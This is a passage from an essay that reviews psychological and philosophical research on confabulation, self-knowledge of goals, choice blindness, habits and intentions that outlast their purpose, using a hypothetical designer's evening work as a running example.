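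The first three studies also have a weakness in how they establish the mistake. If, by chance, more of the men who read the romantic story already liked the topic Jessica was teaching, they would have preferred her session for that reason and truthfully said so. The experimenters would then have seen both results they predicted, a higher preference for her session and a higher interest in her topic, so these are not two independent pieces of evidence. A better test is whether, among men who preferred Jessica's session, those who had read the romantic story rated their interest in her topic higher. They did, but the difference was not large enough to rule out chance in either of the first two studies. In the second study, they were also more inclined to call themselves the kind of person who cares about her topic, and that difference just reached the usual threshold for ruling out chance.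 Bar-Anan and colleagues get a somewhat clearer result by pooling the two comparisons that fell short with a similar one from the third study.

The fourth study avoids this problem. Its 127 students chose between quizzes on American government and American politics, and only then learned that one was "pretty challenging" and the other "fairly easy". The experimenters decided at random which was which, so the difficulty could not have influenced the choice. Among students who had read about earning money, those told they had picked the hard quiz rated their liking for challenges at 6.69 out of 9, compared with 5.56 for those told they had picked the easy one. When offered tips to read next, 59% of the first group chose tips on pursuing challenges over tips on making money, compared with 24% of the second. Students who hadn't read about money showed no such differences.

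The design is neat, but the results are hard to reconcile. The money story changed the choice of only about 15 students in 100, and even that difference could be chance (*p* = .085). If only those students misread themselves, their ratings would have to differ by about 7.5 points on a scale from 1 to 9 to produce an average difference of 1.13. If twice as many students were affected, their ratings would still have to differ by nearly four points. Either the story influenced many people without changing what they chose, or chance inflated the result.

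Another finding from the same study doesn't rely on the story at all. When the students rated nine possible reasons for their choice, difficulty came second, at 4.72 out of 9, although nobody had told them about it until after they chose. (Some may have guessed which quiz would be harder from its title.)

In all four studies, the students misjudged a preference or a trait, such as an interest in health or a taste for challenges, rather than mistaking one goal for another. Bar-Anan and colleagues also say that they didn't check whether their stories and puzzles triggered the pursuit of a goal or only behaviour associated with the idea. So the studies offer some evidence that people draw false conclusions about themselves from what they have just done, but less evidence that they failed to notice a hidden goal.

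### Explanations nobody asked for

All these people invented explanations in answer to a question, which psychologists call provoked confabulation. In spontaneous confabulation, a person explains her behaviour to herself without anyone asking. Parks-Stamm and colleagues studied the spontaneous kind in an "explanatory vacuum", where someone does something that seems to need a reason but has none available.

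The experimenters first had 131 students write down a verb for each of a list of nouns, telling some to be fast and others to be accurate. They then flashed words such as "compete" and "win" on a screen for some of the students, for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to read. Next, the students played "The Cooperative Where's Waldo Game", searching for sets of numbers with a partner who was really a slow computer program. Working fast in this game meant outdoing the partner. The experimenters reasoned that students who had been told to be fast could attribute their rushing to that instruction, but those told to be accurate could not, and would feel bad without knowing why.

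The mood ratings fitted this prediction. Among students who had seen the competitive words, those told earlier to be accurate rated feelings such as guilt and shame at 2.35 out of 7, and those told to be fast rated them at 1.44. In a second experiment with 86 students, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, whether or not the students first had time to reflect on their goals. Parks-Stamm and colleagues conclude that people explain such behaviour automatically.

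The students' answers don't support this. If they had invented an explanation, we would expect them to give it when asked. But in the first experiment, those told to be fast were no more likely than the others to say they had been trying to be fast in the game. In the second, only 19% of those told to be fast mentioned speed when describing their goals, compared with 33% of those told to be accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

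The students also had little to feel guilty about. In the first experiment, those who saw the competitive words found about 22 of the 30 sets that ended the game, and those who saw words about cooperation found about 21. Everyone saw the competitive words in the second experiment and in a third, which measured how many lottery tickets people shared with the partner. Because these two experiments had no comparison group that hadn't seen the words, they can't show that the words had any effect.

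Gantman and colleagues describe several later studies by Marieke Adriaanse and her co-workers. In one, people who had played an antisocial video game gave a fellow student less help with a dull task, felt worse, and then complained more about the laboratory, for example about an uncomfortable chair. The researchers interpret these complaints as invented excuses for helping less. They may be right, but people also tend to complain more when they are in a bad mood, so the complaints may not have been excuses.

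In another of these studies, dieters did a task that exposed them to words about pleasure, then tasted some chocolate. Afterwards they read that demanding tasks make people crave sugar, and they tended to say that the task had been exhausting. Dieters who were told that the words might have influenced them didn't use this excuse. This result is encouraging for everyday life because it suggests that people will drop a false explanation if someone offers them the true one.

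Nearly all the evidence that people invent explanations when the hidden cause is a goal therefore depends on goal priming, whose effects are modest at best and have often failed to replicate. If a prime didn't change what people did, they were right not to mention it. The historian Ruth Leys discusses her book on the rise and fall of this research in an interview with Sutton (2024), *'I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks'*. Gantman and colleagues accept that the effects are small and ask for large replications. In 2017 they knew of no other experiments that had found what Bar-Anan's group found.

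One of Adriaanse's studies used no priming. People ate snacks while watching a video and rated their mood. The next day, the experimenters falsely told some of them that they had eaten far more than they were supposed to. Those in this group who thought of themselves as emotional eaters then remembered feeling worse before eating than they had reported at the time, which gave them a cause for overeating that hadn't happened. This supports the general idea that people fill gaps in their explanations with what they already believe about themselves, but here too the experimenters created the gap.

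### People who knew how they had chosen

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, judged people's explanations much more favourably. They asked people to make 100 choices, each between two options, rather than hiding a cause from them. They then worked out from the choices what had mattered to each person and compared this with what the person said. Their five studies included 1,144 people after exclusions.

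The options were homes to rent or films to watch, and each had nine listed features. Suppose Dana gives the size of a home a weight of 0.75 and its kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, so its value to her is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695. Home B scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.575, and she should choose A. If she cared mostly about kitchens, she should choose B. One choice is weak evidence of her weights, but 100 choices between homes that differ in different ways narrow them down.

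People also take shortcuts. They may base their decision on a single feature, count every feature they care about equally, or note which home is better on each feature but not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models with and without these shortcuts to each person's choices, then asked people how much each feature had mattered and which shortcuts they had used.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
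| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation between a person's reported weights and her fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same for an observer's guesses about that person | about .63 | not tested | about .32 |
| People who described their shortcuts entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The researchers worried that the high correlations might come from people who had used only one feature and just had to name it. About half of those choosing homes had used only one. When they were excluded, the average correlations were still .75, .82 and .52. Guessing would have produced an entirely correct description of the shortcuts about 17% of the time. People did much better than that, although at least half of them got something wrong.

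If people explain their own choices only by watching what they do and applying common sense, as Nisbett and Wilson's readers seem to have done, an observer with the same information should be just as accurate. In this study, each observer saw all the choices one person had made and was paid more for more accurate guesses. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus but were still more accurate, so they must have had some information that the observers lacked.

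Morris and colleagues think people's accuracy about their own choices probably came from introspection, but they don't claim to have proved this. People could instead have relied on memory, as when someone who remembers always hating small flats infers that size mattered to her. If so, one might expect people with more experience of choosing homes or films to be more accurate, but the researchers found no sign of that. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the abilities or personality traits they measured explained the variation.

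They also asked 147 decision researchers and other specialists to predict the average correlation for homes. The average prediction was .44, and only three people guessed as high as .80. The specialists did much better on the shortcuts, predicting that 36% of people would describe them correctly. The field seems to have become too pessimistic about whether people know which factors matter to them, though not about whether they know how they combine those factors.

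### Why the results differ

Nisbett and Wilson say that they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports, so they can't have been very good at picking such situations. But selection still matters, because an experiment in which people were right about an obvious cause would have been no use to them. Morris and colleagues also selected their conditions, telling people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing and presenting the options in tidy tables. They acknowledge that people may be less aware of what influences them when nobody has listed the possible influences.

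The people in these experiments also had very different answers available to them. Asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings is the best quality implies that one of them is, but there was no real difference for them to cite. Jessica always came with a topic, so anyone who preferred her session could also give the topic as the reason, and a single choice couldn't show which explanation was right. In the study of homes, size and kitchens varied separately across 100 choices, and the questionnaire listed every feature and described each shortcut, so people only had to recognise the right answer.

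Researchers in older studies of such choices also wrongly assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds the results. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did, so the earlier researchers could have marked participants wrong for correctly describing a shortcut they had used.

Shoppers in the stockings experiment also could not have observed the cause of their choice. Each shopper saw the stockings once, in one order, so to find out that position mattered, she would have had to see the same pair in other places or watch many other people choose. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have therefore tested the wrong thing, because introspection might tell someone about the process of deciding but was never supposed to reveal what set that process off. If a shopper chose the last pair because she thought it felt finer, and gave that as her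 reason, she described her decision correctly, even if she thought it felt finer only because she came to it last.

This defence doesn't excuse every mistake. The shopper is still wrong if she says that position didn't affect her choice, since she can honestly say only that she didn't notice an effect. The students who named a quiz's difficulty as a reason were wrong about something they could have known, because they were there when they found out how hard the quiz was.

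### Laboratory rates and daily life

None of these experiments sampled the explanations people give in daily life, so their percentages don't measure how often people confabulate there. If Nisbett and Wilson had asked 52 people to choose between nylon stockings and woollen socks for a winter hike, most would probably have given their real reason, and the rate of confabulation would have been lower simply because the question was easier.

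*The Confabulated-Self Hypothesis*, a review of research on how people explain their behaviour to themselves, takes seriously the possibility that people are largely unaware of their goals, but concludes that there isn't enough evidence to tell. It suggests that people often get their goals right because the real reason tends to be easy to think of, plausible and flattering. For example, people who say they are eating because they are hungry are often right. The same way of explaining behaviour would mislead them when a false reason is easier to think of or more flattering than the true one.

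Dana's deadline is that kind of reason. It is respectable, and a designer with several clients nearly always has one, much as Jessica always had a topic. But Dana has opened the laptop on hundreds of evenings, some with a deadline and some without, so she has a better chance of discovering her real goal than a shopper who chooses once. Bar-Anan and colleagues think that looking back over several choices makes this discovery more likely, but they warn that the pattern is harder to see for someone who already has a wrong theory about herself. Dana's partner would learn more by asking her about last Tuesday, when nothing was due, than by trying to estimate how likely she is to be wrong from the number of people who missed a swapped photograph.

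## What do invented explanations show about a person's goals?

If Dana can sincerely say "I have a deadline" on a night when the deadline isn't why she is working, her partner may wonder whether to believe anything she says about what she is after, including that she wants her evenings back. A sceptic could put the worry like this:

1. People sincerely give false explanations of what they do.
2. To the person giving it, a false explanation feels just like a true one.
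3. So when someone says what her goal is, she is interpreting herself, much as an onlooker would.
4. So what she says is no guide to her real goal.

The argument is tempting because there is good evidence for its opening claim, and each later claim seems to follow from the one before.

### Being right about one's reason

Some explanations that look false may be true answers to a different question. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, distinguishes the consideration a person acts on from whatever explains why she acted on it. In his example, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank thinks otherwise only because of a gender bias he doesn't know he has. He is still right about the consideration he acted on.

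Sandis thinks psychologists miss this because they use "reason" in two ways. Mad cow disease may be the reason why a cow died, but it wasn't the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, a box can be the reason why someone buys a detergent without being her reason for buying it. He cites a study from Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), in which housewives tried three boxes of the same detergent for a few weeks. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, but they praised the third. A woman who then bought the third would be acting on her belief that it washed better, and the box would have influenced her by giving her that belief.

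Sandis accepts that some stated reasons are idle, meaning that the person would have done the same whatever she took her reason to be. When Jonathan Haidt's interviewers asked people about harmless violations of taboos, such as incest, people gave up one reason after another as the interviewers showed that it didn't apply, but they rarely changed their minds.

Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, doubts that Sandis can defend the explanations given by shoppers who chose between identical stockings. It would be odd if the shoppers had seen a difference from the start, and even if they had, they gave it too much weight when explaining their choice.

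Suppose a client wants a logo by Thursday, and this matters so much to Dana at nine at night because of her old resolution. When she says "I have a deadline", she correctly states the reason she acted on. If she would have opened the laptop with nothing due, the deadline made no difference. But even if the deadline was her reason, her partner asked about her goal, and the resolution is one of her goals whether or not she considered it that evening. So she can be right about her reason without knowing all her goals.

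### How sure people feel

People who miss a swapped photograph show little sign of doubt when they explain a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) report in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that when people notice a swap, their pupils widen, as they do in surprise. When people miss the swap, their pupils look the same as when there was no swap.

A person's confidence in an answer still has some value as evidence. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, for example that the state should take over schools from local councils, and how confident they were. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with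 them, but the software had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

They had been more confident about the answers they corrected. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 70 out of 100 for those answers and 56 for the altered answers they let stand. In the second, the averages were 77 and 58. If Dana is very sure that she wants free evenings, she is therefore more likely to notice when someone misreports what she wants. (The participants rated their confidence in their opinions, though, not in their explanations of them.)

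Even if true and false explanations felt alike, people might arrive at them in different ways, just as a dream can feel like waking life although dreaming and seeing are different processes. The sceptic therefore needs a further argument that the same process produces both kinds of explanation. Sandis similarly criticises researchers who draw conclusions about ordinary action from hypnosis or brain damage.

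### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers argues that if people know their own attitudes only by interpreting themselves, with more evidence than an onlooker has, then confabulation is what happens when the interpretation goes wrong. He also challenges those who believe in a special way of knowing one's own attitudes to explain why the shoppers didn't use it, find that they had no reason for their choice, and say "I don't know".

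Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that people feel they have willed an action when a thought comes just before the action, fits it, and is its only obvious cause. If Dana thinks "I'd better check my messages" and her hand then moves to the laptop, she will feel that her thought moved her hand, even if the familiar sight of the laptop set off both. But Wegner's theory is about whether she caused the action, and she could be wrong about that and still know what the action was for.

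Keeling replies that if people explained themselves just as they explain others, they would make similar mistakes about both, and they don't seem to. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2007) asked people to describe a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explain what each side had done. People gave reasons for their own behaviour more often than observers of the same behaviour did, while observers more often cited causes such as character.

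Emily Pronin and colleagues (2002) told one person in each pair that they had scored above average on a test of social intelligence, and told the other that they had scored below average. People who thought they had done well had a higher opinion of the test. After the experimenters explained this self-protective tendency, participants recognised it more readily in the other person than in themselves. In a later study, telling participants what the other person had been thinking made almost no difference, so having more evidence about their own thoughts probably doesn't explain the gap.

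Keeling thinks people confabulate because they feel an obligation to know their reasons. If someone says she believes for "no reason" that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, her listener will think something has gone wrong. People want to have met this obligation, so they give too much weight to evidence that they had a reason and overlook evidence that they didn't. A shopper, for instance, may ignore that the stockings look the same to her. Wanting to impress the questioner can't be the whole explanation, because in experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1989), people invented reasons even after the experimenters told them nobody would read what they wrote.

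Keeling acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others. Her proposal is also compatible with the self-interpretation theory, because a wish can distort an inference. But it offers another explanation of confabulation, so the sceptic can't treat confabulation alone as proof that people know their goals only by interpreting themselves. Morris and colleagues' finding that people described their own choices better than observers did also gives some reason to doubt this view, although Carruthers could reply that people simply have more evidence about themselves than observers do.

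Sandis objects that reasons aren't things in the mind that people can find or miss. A client's need for a logo by Thursday is a fact about the client, and Dana acts on it by weighing it and deciding what to do. This explains how she can know about the need without examining her mind, but not how she knows that she acted on it rather than on something else, which is what her partner doubts.

### Last night's reason and tomorrow's plan

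Even if the self-interpretation theory is right, Dana's statements may still be a guide to her goals, because interpretations can be accurate. The neighbour relies entirely on interpretation, and his notes still help him predict what she will do. If interpretation were worthless, the sceptic would have to reject the neighbour's conclusions as well as Dana's.

The experiments on confabulation also mostly test people's explanations of what they have already done, such as "I opened the laptop because of the deadline." Dana's statement "I'm going to stop working in the evenings" is about what she now intends, and she can be right about that even if she is wrong about why she opened the laptop last night.

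A mistake about the past can still spoil her plan. If she thinks only deadlines keep her working, she may expect to stop when the current project ends and take no other precautions. If the real cause is habit, she will carry on working after it ends. She did intend to stop, but waiting for the project to end couldn't work. A better explanation of why she worked on past evenings would help her choose another method.

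Carruthers thinks Dana can also be wrong about having decided to stop. That is possible, but the sceptic would need to show that people are often wrong about what they now intend, and the case of a shopper who doesn't know why she picked a pair of stockings doesn't show that.

### False reasons and hidden intentions

If Dana's partner finds out that she had no deadline, her partner can conclude only that something else brought her to the laptop. It may have been a secret goal, such as avoiding an evening together, but it may also have been a habit or a feature of the situation. The shoppers, for example, had no hidden intention to buy whatever was on the right.

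Sometimes people explain an action that had no intention behind it. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes jumping back from a snake before he was conscious of seeing it. If asked why, he would have said that he thought he'd seen a snake, which he counts as confabulation. Sandis replies that Gazzaniga probably didn't act for a reason. If so, there was no hidden reason for him to get wrong.

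In *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, Murray and Finocchiaro describe a shopper choosing between identical boxes of pasta. Weighing each box to find the fullest would take more time than it could save, so choosing more or less at random is sensible. If someone asks why she took that box, she may still invent a reason, because people like to seem predictable to others.

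They also point out that reviews of research on unconscious influences have found only small effects, or effects limited to particular areas. Catching Dana in a false explanation therefore gives her partner a reason to investigate, but no reason to explain her behaviour by a hidden intention rather than a habit. Her partner would need other evidence of an intention, such as Dana borrowing a phone to answer clients when her laptop is at the repair shop.

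### What good does confabulation do?

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who discusses the stockings experiment in *Stranger than Fiction*, thinks an invented explanation can have benefits even when a better one is available. In Murray and Finocchiaro's summary of her view, invented explanations help people build a better image of themselves, fit their choices together, and maintain their standing with others. A shopper who said she had just picked the stockings on the right would be more accurate, but that explanation would not help her see herself as a competent buyer.

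In a blog post, *Authoring choices and constructing the self*, Bortolotti also connects confabulation with Moran's view that people have authority over attitudes they make up their minds about. A person who gives what she takes to be her best reason for a choice makes the choice her own, even if that reason didn't cause it. She can then relate the choice to her other attitudes, and revise it if the reason turns out to be bad. This is more useful for a political opinion or a relationship than for a pair of stockings.

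Murray and Finocchiaro accept that confabulation has benefits but think Bortolotti relies too much on disputed evidence about unconscious influences. They instead emphasise cooperation, which is easier when people seem predictable and stick to what they have started. Their main example is marriage. They put the chance of divorce at 40% to 60%, but people estimate their own chance at 22.6% on average, and the most common answer is zero. They argue that such optimism helps couples through bad times. But an overconfident forecast doesn't explain one's own action or attitude, so it isn't confabulation in the sense that matters for Dana. The forecast may also be less mistaken than it looks, since happy couples have good reason to expect better than average odds.

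Dana's explanation may also make it harder for her to free up her evenings. "I have a deadline" lets her see herself as a conscientious designer, but it may stop her noticing how often she works without one.

### Explanations that change later choices

People sometimes come to want what they mistakenly think they chose. Johansson and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For six pairs, participants were given a photograph, supposedly of the face they had chosen, and explained their choice. In three of those six, the photograph showed the face they had rejected. Participants then chose again from all the pairs, with no photographs swapped.

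Participants chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. For swaps they had missed, the figure was 43.8%, so they more often chose the face they had originally turned down. When they later rated the faces one by one, they also rated rejected faces higher if a swap had led them to think they had chosen those faces.

The participants may only have grown used to the face in their hand. To check this, the researchers had 20 other people look at either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, without deceiving them about which was which. This group stuck to their original choice 88.3% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one, a difference that could be due to chance. A new group of 20, who explained their choices, stuck to them 83.3% of the time without a swap and 61.6%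 with one. Familiarity therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the groups were too small to rule out that it explains some of it.

Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell whether inventing an explanation mattered, or only believing that one had made the choice, because everyone who experienced a swap also gave reasons. Strandberg and colleagues separated the two by having half of their participants only read out and acknowledge each answer, while the others also explained why they held that view. Everyone answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The table shows the share of later answers that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer.

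| Original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered, and the participant let it stand | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to let an altered answer stand if they had been unsure of their opinion. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. On a 100-point scale, altering an answer moved people's opinions about 12 or 13 points towards the false answer within minutes. After a week, about 5 points of that shift remained in the first experiment and about 7 in the second.

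Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. When people let an altered answer stand, their opinions moved about 30 points within minutes if they had explained it, and about 20 if they had only acknowledged it. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10 points. But across all the altered answers, giving reasons made no reliable difference. People who had to explain themselves corrected somewhat more of the answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), so the people who let answers stand may have differed between the two groups from the start. People who spent longer defending an altered answer they had let stand also didn't change their opinions more. So the experiments are good evidence that a false belief about one's own opinion can change that opinion, but weaker evidence that inventing reasons adds to the change.

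It isn't clear how long such changes last or what produces them. Strandberg and colleagues note that a similar study of faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a change in preference at first but none a week later. But in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people still liked a face more even after learning that their choice of it had been random. *The right face at the wrong place* lists possible causes, including memory, discomfort when a belief and a preference conflict, and a wish to be consistent.

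None of these studies followed anyone's evening routine, so applying them to Dana is partly guesswork. But they give her partner a reason to be careful, because repeatedly telling her that she really lives to please her clients may make it truer.

Dana did not open the laptop last night because of a deadline, and nothing she does now can change that. But she can make the general claim "I only work in the evenings when something is due" true by starting to live by it. If she says it often enough, she may begin to check her calendar at nine and leave the laptop closed when nothing is due. Her partner should then stop treating the claim as false, even though it was false when she first made it.

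## How does a past intention come into conflict with a present one?

Years ago Dana resolved to answer every client the same day, and now she says she is going to stop working in the evenings. The two intentions can conflict only if she still holds the first. If she reconsidered it and gave it up, the new intention has replaced it.

People often drop their plans knowingly. Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026), in *Why do we forget*, asked 102 students to list two plans for the next day and to report the following evening whether they had carried them out. They blamed forgetting for only about 10% to 14% of the plans they hadn't carried out. Other possible reasons included changed priorities, lack of time and tiredness. The students may have misjudged their reasons, and the study left out routine activities like Dana's evenings.

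As far as we know, Dana never decided to give up her old resolution. She only stopped thinking about it, which doesn't cancel an intention. It may still be in force, or it may have left something behind that affects what she does. Even if it no longer influences her at all, it can still make a claim on her. If she promised her clients same-day answers, they can hold her to that. (Which intention ought to win is a separate matter.)

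### Two intentions in force at once

Dana's two intentions don't contradict each other, and she could keep both for years if her clients only wrote before five. They conflict on evenings when a message arrives at eight, so the conflict may have begun long after she made the resolution, perhaps when she took on a client in another time zone.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that a person's intentions should fit together, because she can't plan around two things she can't both do. He also thought that a person tends to stop considering options that would rule out what she already intends. Carruthers explains part of this tendency in *The Will*. When a person notices that an option would interfere with something she already intends, she feels slightly bad about the option, which discourages her from considering it. An active intention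 also directs her attention to whatever would help her carry it out, and suppresses competing thoughts and movements. For example, a student who intends to study for a test starts wondering where the textbook is, and thinks less about his video game.

On this account, Dana should find it hard to plan free evenings while she has the old resolution in mind. But if different goals are active at breakfast and at nine, as Huang and Bargh suggest, she could keep both intentions for a long time because she never considers them together. This would be a conflict between two intentions in the full sense.

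Her partner could test this by asking her to think about both intentions at once and choose. If she gives up the old resolution and stops opening the laptop in the evenings, the resolution was probably still guiding her. If she sincerely gives it up but opens the laptop the next night anyway, something else is probably the cause.

### When a resolution becomes a habit

Many habits begin with a deliberate choice. *Pro-environmental habits* gives the example of someone who intends to floss. If she always flosses after brushing her teeth, she may eventually do it simply because she has just brushed.

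Wendy Wood and David Neal describe how this happens in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface* (2007). At first, Dana opens her laptop only because she resolved to. As she keeps opening it at nine o'clock on the sofa, her memory gradually links that time and place with opening it. After enough evenings, being on the sofa at nine triggers the habit whether or not she still wants what it used to achieve. The link weakens slowly, so a decision at breakfast barely weakens it by that evening.

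Phillippa Lally and colleagues followed people forming such links in *How Are Habits Formed* (2010). They asked 96 volunteers to do one new thing every day in the same situation, such as drinking water after breakfast, and to rate how automatic it felt. Among those whose ratings rose and levelled off smoothly, the median time to get close to the plateau was 66 days, with individual estimates from 18 to 254 days. Dana has had years to form her link, but an action can feel automatic while a goal still guides it, so these ratings don't show when the goal stops guiding it.

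Habits become visible when they lead to an action slip, in which a person does the usual thing despite meaning to do something else. *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* gives the example of a driver who sets off for her new office but, distracted, takes the route to the old one. Her present intention to go to the new office conflicts with a habit left over from when she intended to go to the old one every morning.

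*Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes a case closer to Dana's. Someone turns on the computer to pay her bills, clicks the browser icon, and ends up answering e-mail. The paper treats this as one goal replacing another. That seems right for the replies, even if it isn't right for the first click, because nobody can write a sensible answer to a new question purely from habit. Similarly, habit may lead Dana to open her laptop, and the messages may then give her a goal that she pursues deliberately.

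Some psychologists think habits and goals cooperate more than such slips suggest. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a proposal by Balleine and Dezfouli that people combine familiar actions into a single unit. For example, a regular tea drinker selects "make tea", and the steps then follow automatically. If Dana's evening routine is such a unit, she may still select it each night in pursuit of a goal, and only the steps after that are habitual.

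There is good evidence that habits can outlast the wish they used to serve. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale kind as of the fresh, while people without the habit ate less of the stale kind. This is much like a devaluation test. When the researchers moved the experiment to a meeting room, or had people eat with their non-dominant hand, those with the habit also ate less of the stale popcorn, so it is unlikely that they simply liked popcorn enough to eat it in any condition.

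Laboratory tests of action slips are less informative about daily life. In *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, people did a computer task and also used their own keys after a change of coloured covers. Their slips in the computer task were related only to how much more attention the keys then needed, and hardly at all to the time, effort and mistakes involved in using them.

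Habits and temptations also seem to need different remedies. Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010), in *Can't Control Yourself*, point out that seeing the TV remote can disrupt a plan to go jogging. In their diary studies, people controlled strong habits best by watching for slips and thinking "don't do it". Avoiding the situation helped with temptations but not with strong habits.

A commenter in the discussion of Alexander's posts claims more broadly that most of people's unconscious goals are their own. In the commenter's view, people either share goals such as staying alive with their unconscious, or put goals there because they once thought them useful. The behaviour then continues until the person learns a better way to reach the goal or consciously gives the goal up, which requires knowing what it is.

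The commenter offers no evidence, but the description fits Dana well. However, it doesn't distinguish between a surviving goal of being reliable and a mere habit of opening the laptop, either of which might remain from her earlier decision. If she still has the goal, she may stop working at night once she finds another way to be reliable, such as an automatic reply that promises an answer by ten the next morning. If only the habit is left, the automatic reply will make no difference. Habits can also form without any decision, so we can't infer a forgotten resolution from every fixed routine.

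### Plans that outlast their purpose

An if-then plan can tie a response to a cue without any repetition. An imaginary person, Dana, might plan to answer unread messages after dinner. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), a meta-analysis that measured the benefit of such plans, also supports the explanation that the situation named in the plan comes to mind more easily, so the person notices it sooner. This makes the plan useful, but it may also lead Dana to answer the next message even after she has cancelled the plan.

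A finished intention can continue to affect what people do. *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (Möschl, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) reviews many experiments in which this happened, sometimes so strongly that people carried out the intention again. Outside the laboratory, someone might take her medicine twice. A plan ought to lose its effect when the person drops the goal behind it, and the review also cites experiments in which the effect of if-then plans depended on whether that goal was active.

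Scullin and Bugg (2013), in *Failing to Forget*, studied this mistake with 103 students, whose main task was to judge whether strings of letters were real words. Seventy of them also had to press Q whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" or "dancer", on a coloured background. They kept one hand in their lap, so reaching Q took a definite movement. After these words had appeared four times, the experimenters told the students that the extra task was finished. When one of the words appeared again later, about 25% of the students pressed Q. Almost all (94.3%) said they had believed that the task was over.

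The students don't seem to have been looking out for the word. People watching for special words take longer over ordinary ones, and the 70 students had been slower than the comparison group while the extra task was active. Afterwards they were generally no slower, so seeing the word probably brought the old intention back. The exception was a group who made the mistake near the end of the session, after slowing down considerably. Scullin and Bugg think they were tired, but didn't measure tiredness separately. One student reported, "I felt like I automatically hit the Q", while another, who explained, "better safe than sorry", may have made a new decision.

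In Bugg and Scullin's *Controlling Intentions* (2013), some students never had a chance to press Q before the experimenters told them to stop, because the special words didn't appear in the first part. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors* (2024), Mello, Matos and Albuquerque also tested intentions that people had never carried out. They compared cues on a coloured background with cues that looked like everything else on the screen.

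| Experiment | What happened before the stop instruction | Share who later pressed Q by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scullin and Bugg, word reappears early | Students saw four cues and pressed Q | 29% |
| Scullin and Bugg, word reappears late | Students saw four cues and pressed Q | 22% |
| Bugg and Scullin, first experiment | Students saw four cues and pressed Q | 0% |
| Bugg and Scullin, first experiment | No cue appeared | 56% |
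| Bugg and Scullin, second experiment | Students saw four cues and pressed Q | 0% |
| Bugg and Scullin, second experiment | No cue appeared | 46% |
| Bugg and Scullin, second experiment | Experimenters cancelled the task before it began | 40% |
| Mello and colleagues, coloured background | No cue appeared | 54% |
| Mello and colleagues, plain background | No cue appeared | 23% |

People who had never pressed Q made the most mistakes, which is surprising because practice should have made the mistakes more common if they were habits. One explanation is that unfinished tasks create a tension that keeps them in mind. Bugg and Scullin tested this with 40 students who had to watch for two words but saw only one of them in the first part. All of them had a chance to carry out the intention, so on this explanation few should have made mistakes afterwards. Yet 35% did when the first of the two words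 to appear later was the one they hadn't seen, compared with 10% when it was the one they had. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .06). If it is real, people may have to switch off an intention separately for each cue.

A quarter of the students in the earlier study made the mistake after practising, but nobody in these two groups did. Bugg and Scullin's firmer instruction that the task "should not be performed again" may have helped. The groups had only 50 people in total, so even a true rate of about 6% could have produced no mistakes. More practice, however, can make mistakes more likely. Bugg and Scullin cite an experiment by Pink and Dodson in which distraction increased mistakes among people who had carried out the intention ten times, but not among those who had done so once.

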